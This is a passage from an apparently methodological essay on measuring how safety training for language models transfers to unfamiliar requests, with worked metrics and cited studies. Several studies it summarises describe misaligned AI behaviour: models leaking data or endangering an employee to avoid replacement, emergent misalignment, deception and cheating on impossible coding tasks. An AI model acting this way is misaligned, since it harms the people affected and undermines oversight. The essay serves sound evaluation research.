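A control can receive the right amount of training and still be a poor match if the two models' training prompts differ. The clearest case involves inoculation prompting, a technique for teaching a model one trait from a dataset but not another. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removes it for testing. Because the instruction already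 prompts the model to answer in Spanish, training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

Safety researchers use the same idea to keep bad behaviour in training data from spreading. They usually compare a model trained with the instruction to one trained without it, and test both without it. For the first model, this adds another difference between the training and test prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this difference alone can weaken a trait, because a model that always saw the same instruction in training may partly learn to show the trait only when the instruction is present. They call this effect conditionalization.

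They tested the idea in seven experimental setups by replacing the inoculation prompt with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In most setups, at least some irrelevant prompts weakened the traits. One setup trained models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. An irrelevant prompt significantly reduced the misalignment, and training and testing with two different default system prompts also reduced it.

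The effect did not hold in the setup with Spanish and capitals, where irrelevant prompts made both traits generalize better to unfamiliar requests. Each result also comes from a single training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the reported benefit of inoculation in at least some cases, but they can't say how much.

Their proposed control is to reword the inoculation prompt, often in thousands of ways, so that training no longer contains one fixed phrase. If a trait returns when the wording varies, the fixed phrase was probably suppressing it. In one setup, they trained models to answer in French, the wanted trait, and playfully, the unwanted one. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits, while varied wording restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. But in most other setups, the unwanted trait came back too. Rewording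 may also weaken genuine inoculation, so the change it produces does not measure conditionalization alone.

Irrelevant prompts can serve as a placebo. Suppose a bad trait appears in 30% of answers after ordinary training, 20% after training with an irrelevant prompt and 5% after training with an inoculation prompt. Training with the inoculation prompt lowers the rate by 25 points, but only 15 of them depend on the prompt's content.

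*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports such a comparison on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Conditionalization therefore doesn't explain the whole effect in that study.

The same confound can make ordinary safety training appear to transfer badly. If a developer puts the same system prompt before every training example and in-distribution test item but leaves it out of the shifted test, the retained share will reflect the missing prompt as well as the new topic or attack. Running both test sets with and without the prompt would separate the two effects.

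### Several comparison arms at once

A study with more than one baseline lets readers choose the comparison that fits their question. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Model Spec Midtraining*, published by Anthropic. They trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of how an AI system should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that follow it. The held-out shift was an agentic test in which a model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might soon be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

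One of their comparison models received only the fine-tuning, with its reasoning written out. This training was based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. The table gives the share of tests in which each model took a harmful action.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 68% | 54% |
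| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |
| Gain over the instruction-tuned model | 63 points | 47 points |
| Gain over fine-tuning with reasoning | 43 points | 7 points |

The full method looks similarly successful on both models when the baseline is the instruction-tuned model. A second baseline, the model fine-tuned with reasoning but without the documents, shows that this fine-tuning already provided 40 of the 47 points of improvement on Qwen3, but only 20 of the 63 on Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues write that neither the documents nor the fine-tuning came close to the combined result on its own. This is true for Qwen2.5, but it understates how much fine-tuning alone achieved on Qwen3.

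The difference on Qwen3 may be smaller still. When Baines and colleagues retested the published models, they measured 14.0% for fine-tuning with reasoning and 10.7% for the full method, an improvement of 3.3 points. Their results for Qwen2.5 were close to the original ones.

The gain over fine-tuning also depends on how much fine-tuning the comparison model receives. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the most data, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up with the full method on Qwen3, and both approached zero failures, so the test was too easy to tell them apart.

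The fine-tuned comparison model was not trained on the specification documents or on neutral text in their place, so it is not a fully matched control. A separate experiment matched the amount of training more closely, using the same number of tokens for each of three specifications that shared five rules. One specification contained only the rules, one explained the values behind them and one added more detailed rules. With rules alone, Qwen2.5 misused its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% with explanations. Since the amount of training was the same, the extra documents alone can't explain these differences.

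#### Measuring whether two stages work together

Li and colleagues argue that the documents change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. To test that claim, researchers need four models: one with both stages, one with each stage alone and one with neither. If T is the rate at which a model shows the intended trait, the interaction is

T_both − T_fine-tuning only − T_documents only + T_neither

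A positive value means the combined effect of the two stages is larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the rate is 20% with neither stage, 30% with either one alone and 60% with both, the interaction is 60 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 20 percentage points.

Baines and colleagues calculated this interaction for a simpler experiment from the original work. Models were trained first on documents that explain a preference for certain cheeses, either by their low price or by their connection with America, and then on the cheese preferences alone. The experiment tested whether the models would then prefer cheap or American things in general. Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Even when the interaction is zero, the documents may have an effect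 that simply adds to the effect of the second stage.

The replication also found a problem with a starting value. The original paper tested whether the full method resists fine-tuning examples that contradict the specification. On Qwen2.5, its curve started at about 50% misalignment with no contradictory examples, although the paper elsewhere reported 5% for the same condition. A model that already fails half the time has less room to get worse, so the curve made the method look robust. When Baines and colleagues retrained the model, misalignment started at 6%, then rose to 31% when 2% of the examples were contradictory and to 67% when 20% were. The method still did better than fine-tuning alone at every level they tested.

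### Ceiling models

The baseline shows how a model performed before safety training. Measuring how much more it could have improved requires a ceiling model, which is trained directly on the shifted kind of data.

In the running example, method A lowered the failure rate on shifted items from 30% to 15%. Suppose a ceiling model, trained directly on shifted data, fails on 12%. Direct training then gains 18 points, and A gained 15 of them, or 83%, without seeing any shifted data. A's retained share is only 30% because its gain was much larger in distribution, but direct training would add only 3 more points.

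An early benchmark used this kind of ceiling to study reward models, which judge which of two answers is better. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts, such as training on programming questions and testing on American history. They collected 15 difficult ones into the GENIES benchmark. For each shift, they measured three accuracies on the target data:

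- S is the accuracy of a model tuned only on the source data.
- Z is the accuracy of a baseline that always picks the answer the pretrained model finds more probable.
- T is the accuracy of the best model tuned on the target kind of data, which they call target-tuned capability.

From these they defined two scores:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Elicitation treats T as the share of examples the model can judge correctly, and measures how many of those it gets right after training on other data. Differential elicitation subtracts what the baseline already achieved. It divides by T rather than the attainable gain T − Z, so even a model that matches the ceiling scores less than 100%. The next table applies both scores to the running example, with a ceiling of 88% and the share of safe answers in place of accuracy.

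| | Elicitation | Differential elicitation | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Method B | 91% | 11% | 56% |
| Method A | 97% | 17% | 83% |
| Ceiling model | 100% | 20% | 100% |

On the GENIES benchmark, the best method scored 12% on differential elicitation, out of a possible 48% or so, and a standard form of fine-tuning scored 4%. Subtracting the baseline was important because good results often came from preferences the pretrained model already had. Across all 69 shifts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy correlated with the baseline's at 0.7.

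These results come from LLaMA models that are now several years old, and they concern judging answers rather than writing them. The later studies of weak supervision described earlier keep the idea of a ceiling but use a different formula. They use performance gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues also introduced in 2023 and which divides by the attainable gain.

#### The ceiling's own training budget

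The main objection to using a ceiling model is that the transfer score then depends on how well somebody trained the ceiling. A's 83% assumes a ceiling that fails on 12% of shifted items. With more data or a better method, the ceiling might fail on only 5%, and A's share would drop to 60%, as in the earlier calculation, even though A's model is the same. A team could therefore improve its reported transfer by training a weak ceiling.

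Clymer and colleagues dealt with this by trying seven tuning methods and keeping the best, using no more than 650 target examples. They limited the data because the ceiling was meant to draw out abilities the model already had, and more examples might have taught it new ones. They acknowledge that even limited tuning can teach new skills. Tuning can also reward shortcuts. In their sycophancy tests, certain phrases in the prompts always appeared with the correct answer, so they removed those phrases from the data used for the ceiling.

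A ceiling model for safety could take a similar shortcut. If it is trained on one family of jailbreaks, it might learn to refuse anything in that format, including harmless requests. Its failure rate would then be close to zero, and methods that don't use this shortcut would look poor by comparison. Researchers should therefore report the ceiling model's over-refusal rate along with its failure rate.

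The ceiling model's training budget matters much more when comparing shares of attainable gain from two papers than when comparing methods with the same baseline and ceiling, because the ranking of those methods stays the same. Researchers can help by giving the ceiling model as many examples as the safety training used and by publishing its failure rate at several smaller budgets. If the failure rate is still falling at the largest budget, the reported share is probably too high.

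Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is cheap, even if each shift needs its own ceiling model, but every extra comparison at the pretraining stage is expensive. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their fairly small models took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost $35,000. Data can be a harder limit than money, because nobody can train a ceiling model on a kind of jailbreak that doesn't exist yet.

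An existing result can sometimes serve as a rough ceiling. In the dispatching experiment, the models fully followed every rule that the fine-tuning examples demonstrated. If the two missing rules are equally easy to learn, training directly on them would also bring compliance close to 100%. On that assumption, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 of the 81 attainable percentage points for GLM-4.5-Air (42%) and 11 of 74 for the Gemma model (15%).

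## Combining many held-out shifts into one figure

Safety training can transfer well to new languages and badly to new jailbreaks, so developers usually test on more than one held-out shift and then have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a developer tests a model on four shifts, with 200 items in each test set.

| Held-out shift | Untrained baseline | Trained model | Gain | Relative reduction |
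|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% |
| New topic | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 50% |
| New jailbreaks | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 16% |
| Mild requests | 1% | 3% | −2 points | −200% |

The developer could summarize these results in at least six ways.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | Average of the four gains | 10.3 points |
| Mean of ratios | Average of the four relative reductions | −21% |
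| Ratio of means | Mean gain divided by mean baseline | 34% |
| Worst shift | Smallest gain | −2 points |
| Share improved | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Share improved significantly | 2 of 4 | 50% |

(The gain on new jailbreaks is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it doesn't count as significant.)

### The mean of ratios and the ratio of means

The mean of ratios is negative because of the mild requests, on which the untrained model failed twice and the trained model six times. If the counts had been three and five, the mean of ratios would be +12% instead of −21%, while the ratio of means would rise only from 34% to 35%. Leaving out the mild requests would raise the mean of ratios to 39% and the ratio of means to 36%.

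The ratio of means is more stable because it weights each relative reduction by the baseline failure rate on that shift. With B for the baseline and r for the relative reduction,

ratio of means = (B₁r₁ + B₂r₂ + … + Bₖrₖ) / (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ)

The mild requests get less than 1% of the weight here, and the new jailbreaks get 41%. This is the right weighting for a developer who wants to know what fraction of all failures the training removed, if users make the four kinds of request equally often. But if most real requests are mild, the possible tripling of failures on them could matter more than everything else in the table.

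Physics teachers face the same choice with normalized gain, their name for headroom closed. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) credits Bao with showing that the gain calculated from class averages generally differs from the average of the students' individual gains. The difference reflects whether students who started lower gained more or less. Similarly, if the ratio of means across shifts is well above the mean of ratios, as it is here, training removed a larger fraction of failures where the baseline was high.

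*Prompt2Skill* (2026), which concerns instructions for language models rather than safety, reports an average improvement of 83.0% over one comparison method across 19 pairs of models and benchmarks. It also warns, as not all published averages do, that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) instead uses a ratio of means. It divides the average transferred effect by the average original effect and reports the result with an interval, such as 44.1% (34.7% to 51.7%).

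For the retained share, the two methods usually agree. If every shift is compared with the same in-distribution test, every gain has the same denominator, so dividing before or after averaging gives the same answer. The methods differ only when each shift has its own denominator, as with relative reduction, headroom closed or a separate ceiling model for each shift. (The geometric mean of closed fractions, which Chen and colleagues used, also depends heavily on the weakest result.)

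### The worst shift and the share of tests improved

The result on the worst shift is the natural summary when attackers can choose their method, because they will look for one that works. The developer still has to decide whether "worst" means the smallest gain or the highest failure rate after training. In the example, the mild requests have the smallest gain, but the new jailbreaks have by far the highest failure rate, and an attacker would choose those.

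The smallest gain is also biased downwards when there are many shifts. If training has the same true effect on 20 shifts and each measured gain has a standard error of 4 points, the smallest measured gain will be about 7.5 points below the true effect on average. Adding tests can lower a team's worst result but can't raise it, so comparing two papers by their worst shifts is unfair unless they used the same tests.

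Counting improved tests avoids denominators and works even when the tests use different scales. Its main weakness is that a rise of 0.1 points counts as much as a rise of 20. Training with no effect would also raise about half of the scores by chance, so the baseline for the count is about half the tests rather than zero. Counting only significant improvements fixes the baseline problem, but the count then depends on how many items each test has, so a developer could raise it by using larger test sets without changing the model.

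### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The weak correlations between alignment evaluations came from a study by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, which also reports enough results to compare several of these summaries. The researchers used a language model to write realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. The conversations target 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and each comes with criteria for a good answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that showed the targeted trait.

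These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. The baseline was a matched control, trained from the same model with the same amount of computation, but only on the usual data.

In the in-distribution test, which used new conversations covering seven of the traits, the baseline scored 40.6 out of 100 and the trained model scored 60.7, a gain of 20.1 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran 53 evaluations that other researchers or OpenAI teams had built independently, covering deception, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour.

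| Summary of the 53 evaluations | Result |
|---|---|
| Improved | 44 (83%) |
| Improved significantly | 30 (57%) |
| Became significantly worse | 3 (6%) |
| Mean gain | 9.1 points |
| Mean gain divided by in-distribution gain | 45% |

All five lines describe the same two models. The first is the one in the paper's abstract, which reports that training improved performance on over 80% of the evaluations. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues also report 44 out of 53, without mentioning the three significant declines.

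The first line is strong evidence that the training helped. If each evaluation were an independent coin toss, the chance of 44 or more improvements would be less than one in a million. The evaluations aren't fully independent, because several measure similar behaviour, and the published error bars cover variation between test samples rather than between training runs. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain a result this lopsided.

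The counts of significant results use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among those results. Without it, 53 tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average if training had no effect. Of the 44 improvements, 14 were not significant, though some of these may be real effects that the tests were too small to detect.

#### Why 45% is only a rough figure

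Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report the 45% retained share, which is calculated here from their published averages (9.1/20.1). The 49% in their paper is a different measure, the relative increase in the in-distribution score from 0.406 to 0.607.

The denominator depends on the choice of traits. The gain was 14.4 points for metacognitive transparency (showing assumptions and uncertainty) and 23.7 points for resisting decisions based on status or dominance. Dividing 9.1 by these gains gives retained shares of 63% and 38%.

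The numerator averages scores that measure different things. Some are based on how often a model misbehaves, and others on the quality of its medical advice. The evaluations also differ in headroom, the room left for improvement. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, the score rose 17.5 points, from 0.825 to 1.000, which closed all of the headroom. A rise of 9.4 points on a test of mental health support, from 0.385 to 0.479, closed only 15% of it. The first gain is about twice the second in points, but more than six times the second as a share of headroom.

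An average can also hide large differences between groups of tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from ChatGPT and other production traffic, processed to protect privacy. Readers can work out the results for the other 37 from the totals.

| Evaluations | Share improved | Mean gain | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with production data | 88% | 3.6 points | 18% |
| Other 37 | 81% | 11.5 points | 57% |
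| All 53 | 83% | 9.1 points | 45% |

Training transferred slightly better to production data when measured by the share of tests improved, but less than a third as well when measured by the mean gain. The production tests may have had less room for improvement, if models rarely misbehave in ordinary use. Jagadeesh and colleagues use these tests to argue that the model didn't only learn to behave well on artificial tests. The 14 improvements out of 16 support that argument, but the 3.6-point mean gain is more useful to a developer who wants to predict the effect on real users.

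#### Refusals and mixed averages

The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. On the test of emotional reliance, where the model scored a perfect 1.000, it refused 40% of requests, compared with 7% for the baseline.

To check whether refusals explained the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on items that neither refused. Scores rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points. Seven of the 20 are the in-distribution trait tests, where the average gain was 19.9 points. The average gain on the other 13 was 6.1 points, and more than a quarter of their total gain came from one test of cheating on impossible programming tasks. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since 12 of those 13 scores still rose. But the 11.0-point average should not be read as transfer,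 because it includes the in-distribution tests. Dividing it by the in-distribution gain would give a retained share of 55%, while dividing the 6.1-point average by that gain gives 31%.

#### Training on health conversations alone

In the main experiment, the training conversations covered so many domains and traits that some evaluations may not have been far from them. For example, the training rewarded truthfulness, and many of the evaluations test for deception. Across OpenAI's models, the trait score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with DeceptionBench, one of these evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it is unclear to what extent the evaluations are truly out of distribution.

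They therefore trained another model with only health conversations in the substituted 5%, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, significantly on 14, and was significantly worse on one. The mean gain was 11.3 points and the median 12.6. The score for not cheating on the impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score on a broad test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which was not significant.

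This is better evidence of transfer than the main result, because knowledge about health can't directly help a model avoid cheating on code. The shift is still only partial, since honesty matters in both domains. The two averages come from different sets of evaluations, so the fact that 11.3 is larger than 9.1 doesn't show that narrower training transferred better. The study gives no in-distribution score for the health-only model, so its retained share can't be calculated.

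The reverse experiment left out health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations. Another control used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This significantly improved none of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved seven. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the training rewarded, not from the subject matter of the conversations.

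#### The same models under hostile instructions

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether instructions to adopt a harmful persona would undo the training. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health evaluations.

| Added instruction | Baseline | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 6.0 points |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 | 6.5 points |
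| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 | 19.2 points |
| Harmful mental health adviser | 0.184 | 0.423 | 23.9 points |

The smallest gain came with no added instruction, where the model was already fairly well behaved. The lowest score after training was 0.336, with the bad medical adviser, so a report of the worst shift should use that score. It is more than double the baseline's 0.144 but still below what the baseline scored with no added instruction.

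### Profiles of transfer

Instead of combining the shifts, researchers can arrange them from near to far and report a result for each. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, did this for programming problems. They started with 64 training problems and built four sets of test problems, each sharing less with the originals:

- D1 has the same problem, but the model must solve it in C++ instead of Python.
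- D2 has the same underlying task with a completely new story.
- D3 has a different problem that calls for the same family of algorithms.
- D4 has a recent problem chosen without regard to the original.

Another level, D0, is the original problem and measures memorization. The researchers compared several ways of teaching a 4-billion-parameter model, including in-context learning, which puts a solved example in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, and reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of problems solved.

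| Level | In-context learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| D1, new programming language | +33 | +25 |
| D2, new story | +35 | +6 |
| D3, same family of algorithms | −7 | +10 |
| D4, unrelated problem | −12 | +9 |
| Average | +12 | +12 |

(The averages are calculated from the rounded gains. Zhang and colleagues print 10 points for in-context learning, which doesn't match their own four figures.)

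The averages are the same, but the methods suit different users. In-context learning is much better for someone who can supply a solved version of the same task, but it does harm when the example solves a different problem. Reinforcement learning helps at every level. Zhang and colleagues capture some of this difference by also calculating a near–far gap, which is the average headroom closed on D1 and D2 minus the average on D3 and D4. The gap is 58 points for in-context learning and 8 for reinforcement learning.

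Of the two methods in the table, in-context learning solved 65% of the original problems (D0) and this checkpoint of reinforcement learning solved 49%. Zhang and colleagues compare checkpoints with similar D0 scores where possible, for the same reason that retained shares are easiest to compare at similar in-distribution gains. At about 60% on D0, reinforcement learning gained 30, 10, 9 and 13 points on the four levels, while supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions gained 17 and 2 points on the first two, lost 5 on the third and gained nothing on the fourth.

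Profiles can also reveal a drawback that tests on nearby shifts would miss. When the researchers added hints during reinforcement learning, the model reached 60% on D0 after 60 to 70 steps instead of 170. On D1 and D2 it did about as well as the model trained without hints, but it did worse on D3 and D4.

A safety team could build a similar profile from a single training request, such as one for a phishing email. The nearest test might be a translation of that request, the next might be a new story with the same aim, and more distant ones might be requests for help with another kind of fraud or an unrelated crime.

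### Ordering shifts by distance

A profile is easy to read only if its levels are in the right order, and even the programming study leaves some doubt about its ordering. Reinforcement learning gained more on D4 than on D3 at four of the five checkpoints, although D4 is supposed to be the more distant shift. With 64 problems per level, chance could explain differences of a few points, and the four checkpoints are not independent because they share a training method and test problems.

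The distance between these two levels is also hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues scored how similar the problem texts were to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1. D3 and D4 scored almost the same, at 0.373 and 0.346. The levels differ mainly in their algorithms, and that difference may affect a model less than it affects a programmer.

A falling profile could also partly reflect harder problems, since the average difficulty rating rises from 1,706 on D1 to 2,076 on D4. This effect seems modest, because the untrained model solved 24% of D1 and 22% of D4. Reporting the untrained model's score at every level would allow the same check for safety tests.

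Many safety shifts can't be ranked on a single scale of distance. It isn't obvious whether a Zulu translation is further from an English fraud request than a jailbreak or a question about weapons is. A developer could order the shifts by how much of the gain each one retained, but then the profile would slope downwards by construction and couldn't be evidence that transfer falls with distance.

### Transfer matrices

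When shifts differ in more than one way, a table can keep the differences separate. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used one to study how emergent misalignment spreads. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to make 12 kinds of request. For each kind, they trained a model on bad answers to those requests and tested it on all 12 kinds, which gave a matrix of 144 failure rates.

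Misalignment spread more to requests with the same task than to those with the same domain. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring tended to give bad tutoring on other subjects more than bad critiques of medical texts. A study that varied only the topic would have found broad transfer and missed how much that transfer depends on the task.

Askin and colleagues found a sharper version of this pattern in a small model trained on artificial sequences, where every task has two valid answers and the researchers label one misaligned. Training on the misaligned answer to one task in one domain raised the rate of misaligned answers on that task by 84 to 93 points across all five domains. The rate rose by 59 to 78 points on a second task, 28 to 39 on a third, 11 to 21 on two more and about zero on the last. The average rise over the six tasks is roughly 37 points, which would be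 a poor prediction for most of them.

#### Reading the rows and columns

Some cells of a matrix are high because the requests tend to elicit bad answers regardless of what the model learned. The next table shows this for student models trained to imitate a misaligned teacher. Each row gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Teacher trained on bad answers to | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries | Average |
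|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 | 52.8 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 16.4 |

In the first row, the student failed more often on medical advice than on the medical tutoring that its teacher had been trained to get wrong. In the second, it failed almost as often on medical advice as on sports summaries, though the two share neither a domain nor a task. Advice probably leaves more room for a harmful answer than a summary does. To test this, Askin and colleagues had a language model rate, without seeing any answers, how easily each request could lead to a coherent but harmful answer. Requests with higher ratings produced more misalignment after training.

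A low value in a cell can therefore mean that little transferred or that the requests left little room for failure. The upper limit on the retained share is meant to resolve the same ambiguity. Comparing cells in the same column removes most of this ambiguity, because they share the same test requests. Researchers can also balance the test sets. Askin and colleagues did this for a separate collection of 240 requests, which has equal numbers of requests with low, medium and high ratings for every task.

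With 144 cells, some will look unusual by chance. Grouping them makes the results easier to read and more precise. For any one training set in the 12-part grid, two test sets share its task but not its domain, three share its domain but not its task, and six share neither. Reporting an average for each group would show which kind of change matters. A single average over all 11 test sets would give the last group more than half the weight only because it is the largest.

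Sometimes an average loses little of the information in a matrix. When Askin and colleagues retrained the misaligned models on good answers, most choices of domain and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever kind of bad training had caused it. However, these models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, which may have made good behaviour easy to restore. Safety training might transfer less evenly in a model that has never had any before.

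## The same results under different metrics

The same four failure rates can look like strong transfer under one metric and weak transfer under another, even when a study has only one held-out shift and needs no averaging. The metrics disagree because the two test sets usually have different failure rates before safety training.

Suppose training lowers the failure rate on one test set from 60% to 50%, a drop of 10 percentage points or one sixth of the failures. On a second set, where the untrained model fails on 12% of items, the same drop in percentage points would lower the rate to 2%, while the same relative reduction would lower it to 10%. If both sets had started at 60%, either kind of reduction would lower the second set's rate to 50%.

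Each metric that compares the two test sets implies a definition of full transfer. A retained share of 100% means equal gains in points, while a ratio of relative reductions of 1 means training removed equal fractions of the failures. When the baselines differ, no training that has any effect can meet both definitions, because equal gains divided by unequal baselines give unequal fractions.

### Log-odds

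A third definition of equal improvement uses the odds of failure, the number of failures per safe answer. A failure rate of 60% means 60 failures for every 40 safe answers, so the odds are 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. Taori and colleagues used this function, called the logit, to straighten their curves.

The fall from 60% to 50% divides the odds of failure by 1.5, from 1.5 to 1. Dividing the second test set's odds by 1.5 would lower its failure rate from 12% to 8.3%, a third answer to the same question.

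The corresponding transfer figure is the log-odds share:

log-odds share = (log-odds(B_shift) − log-odds(T_shift)) / (log-odds(B_in) − log-odds(T_in))

An effect measured in log-odds never predicts a failure rate below 0% or above 100%, and it has the same size whether the analyst counts failures or safe answers.

When failures are rare, the odds almost equal the failure rate, so the log-odds share is close to the ratio of the logarithms of the two fold reductions. When failure rates are between about 30% and 70%, log-odds are almost linear in the failure rate, so the log-odds share behaves much like the retained share.

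The main practical difficulty with log-odds is that they are minus infinity when the failure rate is zero. To avoid this, analysts often add half a failure and half a safe answer to the counts. The log-odds are then −6.0 for no failures in 200 items and −8.3 for no failures in 2,000. If a model never fails, its developer could therefore increase the measured effect just by testing it on more items.

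### Comparisons that depend on the scale

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the two-by-two table, the factors are training and test set, and the difference of differences measures their interaction in percentage points. For method B, it is 10 points.

That interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, since B divided the failure rate by 1.5 on both test sets. It reverses if the metric is the average number of requests per failure, which B raised by 0.83 in distribution (from 1.67 to 2.5) and by 1.67 under the shift (from 3.33 to 5). Depending on the scale, the effect under the shift is therefore half as large as the in-distribution effect, the same size or twice as large.

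Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists about this problem. In his hypothetical memory experiment, people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, and the share of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how memory quality translates into correct answers, which nobody observes directly. Loftus drew four possible rising curves for this relationship. Under two of them, people do forget faster in that condition. Under another, they forget equally fast in both, and under the last, they forget faster in the other condition.

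*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example suggested by Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are the same size when measured in kilometres per hour, but not when measured in hours per kilometre.

Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some monotone rescaling, which keeps the values in the same order, makes the two effects equal. They examined the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, which contained 66 significant interactions in two-by-two tables. Only four were clearly nonremovable, although about half of the classifications relied on reading graphs. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the distinction.

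A company that wants fewer harmful answers cares about the failure rate itself, and percentage points are the right scale for counting the failures that training prevented. Loftus's argument that a response rate matters only for what it reveals about the mental process behind it is therefore only partly true of safety tests. Percentage points become a problem when researchers use failure rates to infer how much of what a model learned also applies to unfamiliar requests.

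### Crossing patterns

Some comparisons come out the same way on every monotone scale. Method A lowered the failure rate from 60% to 10% in distribution and from 30% to 15% under the shift. The range from 10% to 60% contains the whole range from 15% to 30%. However an analyst stretches or compresses the scale, the first range stays longer than the second, so A's effect is larger in distribution on every monotone scale. In symbols, for any increasing function f,

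f(60%) − f(10%) > f(30%) − f(15%)

This is a crossover interaction in Loftus's sense, because the model failed more often in distribution than on the other test set before training and less often afterwards. Method B's ranges, 40% to 60% and 20% to 30%, don't overlap, so the choice of scale can make either effect look larger.

A table also crosses if training lowers the failure rate on one test set and raises it on the other. Rescaling can't turn a rise into a fall if it keeps the values in order. For example, Olmo-3-7B became less safe in Amharic while its average failure rate in the trained languages fell, and this difference in direction didn't depend on the metric.

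Olmo-3-7B's average failure rate fell from 24.3% to 2.8% in the trained languages and from 15.1% to 3.3% in the held-out ones. The held-out rate started lower and ended higher, so training had a larger effect in the trained languages on every scale. The size of the shortfall still depends on the metric, since the retained share is 55% and the ratio of relative reductions is 0.88. The conclusion that the effect was larger on every scale also depends on the half-point difference after training being real.

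*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives an easy rule for recognising these cases: the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable. The three effects are the average effect of training, the average difference between the test sets, and the interaction, measured as half the difference of differences.

| | Method A | Method B |
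|---|---|---|
| Average effect of training | 32.5 points | 15 points |
| Average difference between test sets | 12.5 points | 25 points |
| Interaction | 17.5 points | 5 points |

For B, the interaction is the smallest effect, so changing the metric can remove it. For A, the smallest effect is the difference between the test sets, and the interaction remains.

#### Equal rates and sampling error

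Tables in which two of the rates are equal lie on the border between the two types. If the untrained model fails equally often on both test sets, training had the larger effect, on every scale, on the set with the lower failure rate afterward. The retained share then equals the ratio of relative reductions, because both reductions have the same denominator. A developer who can choose the shifted items could therefore avoid much of the disagreement between metrics by matching the baselines, as long as they don't use the same answers to select items and to measure the baseline.

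Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline because researchers can't easily prove that two rates are exactly equal. They warn especially against relying on conditions that are too easy or too hard. If a trained model almost never fails on either set, the test may not detect a difference that would appear with harder requests.

Sampling error can also create or hide a crossing. With 200 items in each cell, the 5-point difference between A's two final failure rates is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so its crossing could easily be due to chance. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) is about statistical tests for removable interactions, the formal version of this problem.

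### Rapid Response: 94%, 49% or 6%

Two studies from 2024 report enough numbers to compare the metrics on real results. Both used models that are now several generations old, so they serve here as worked examples rather than estimates of how well current safety training transfers.

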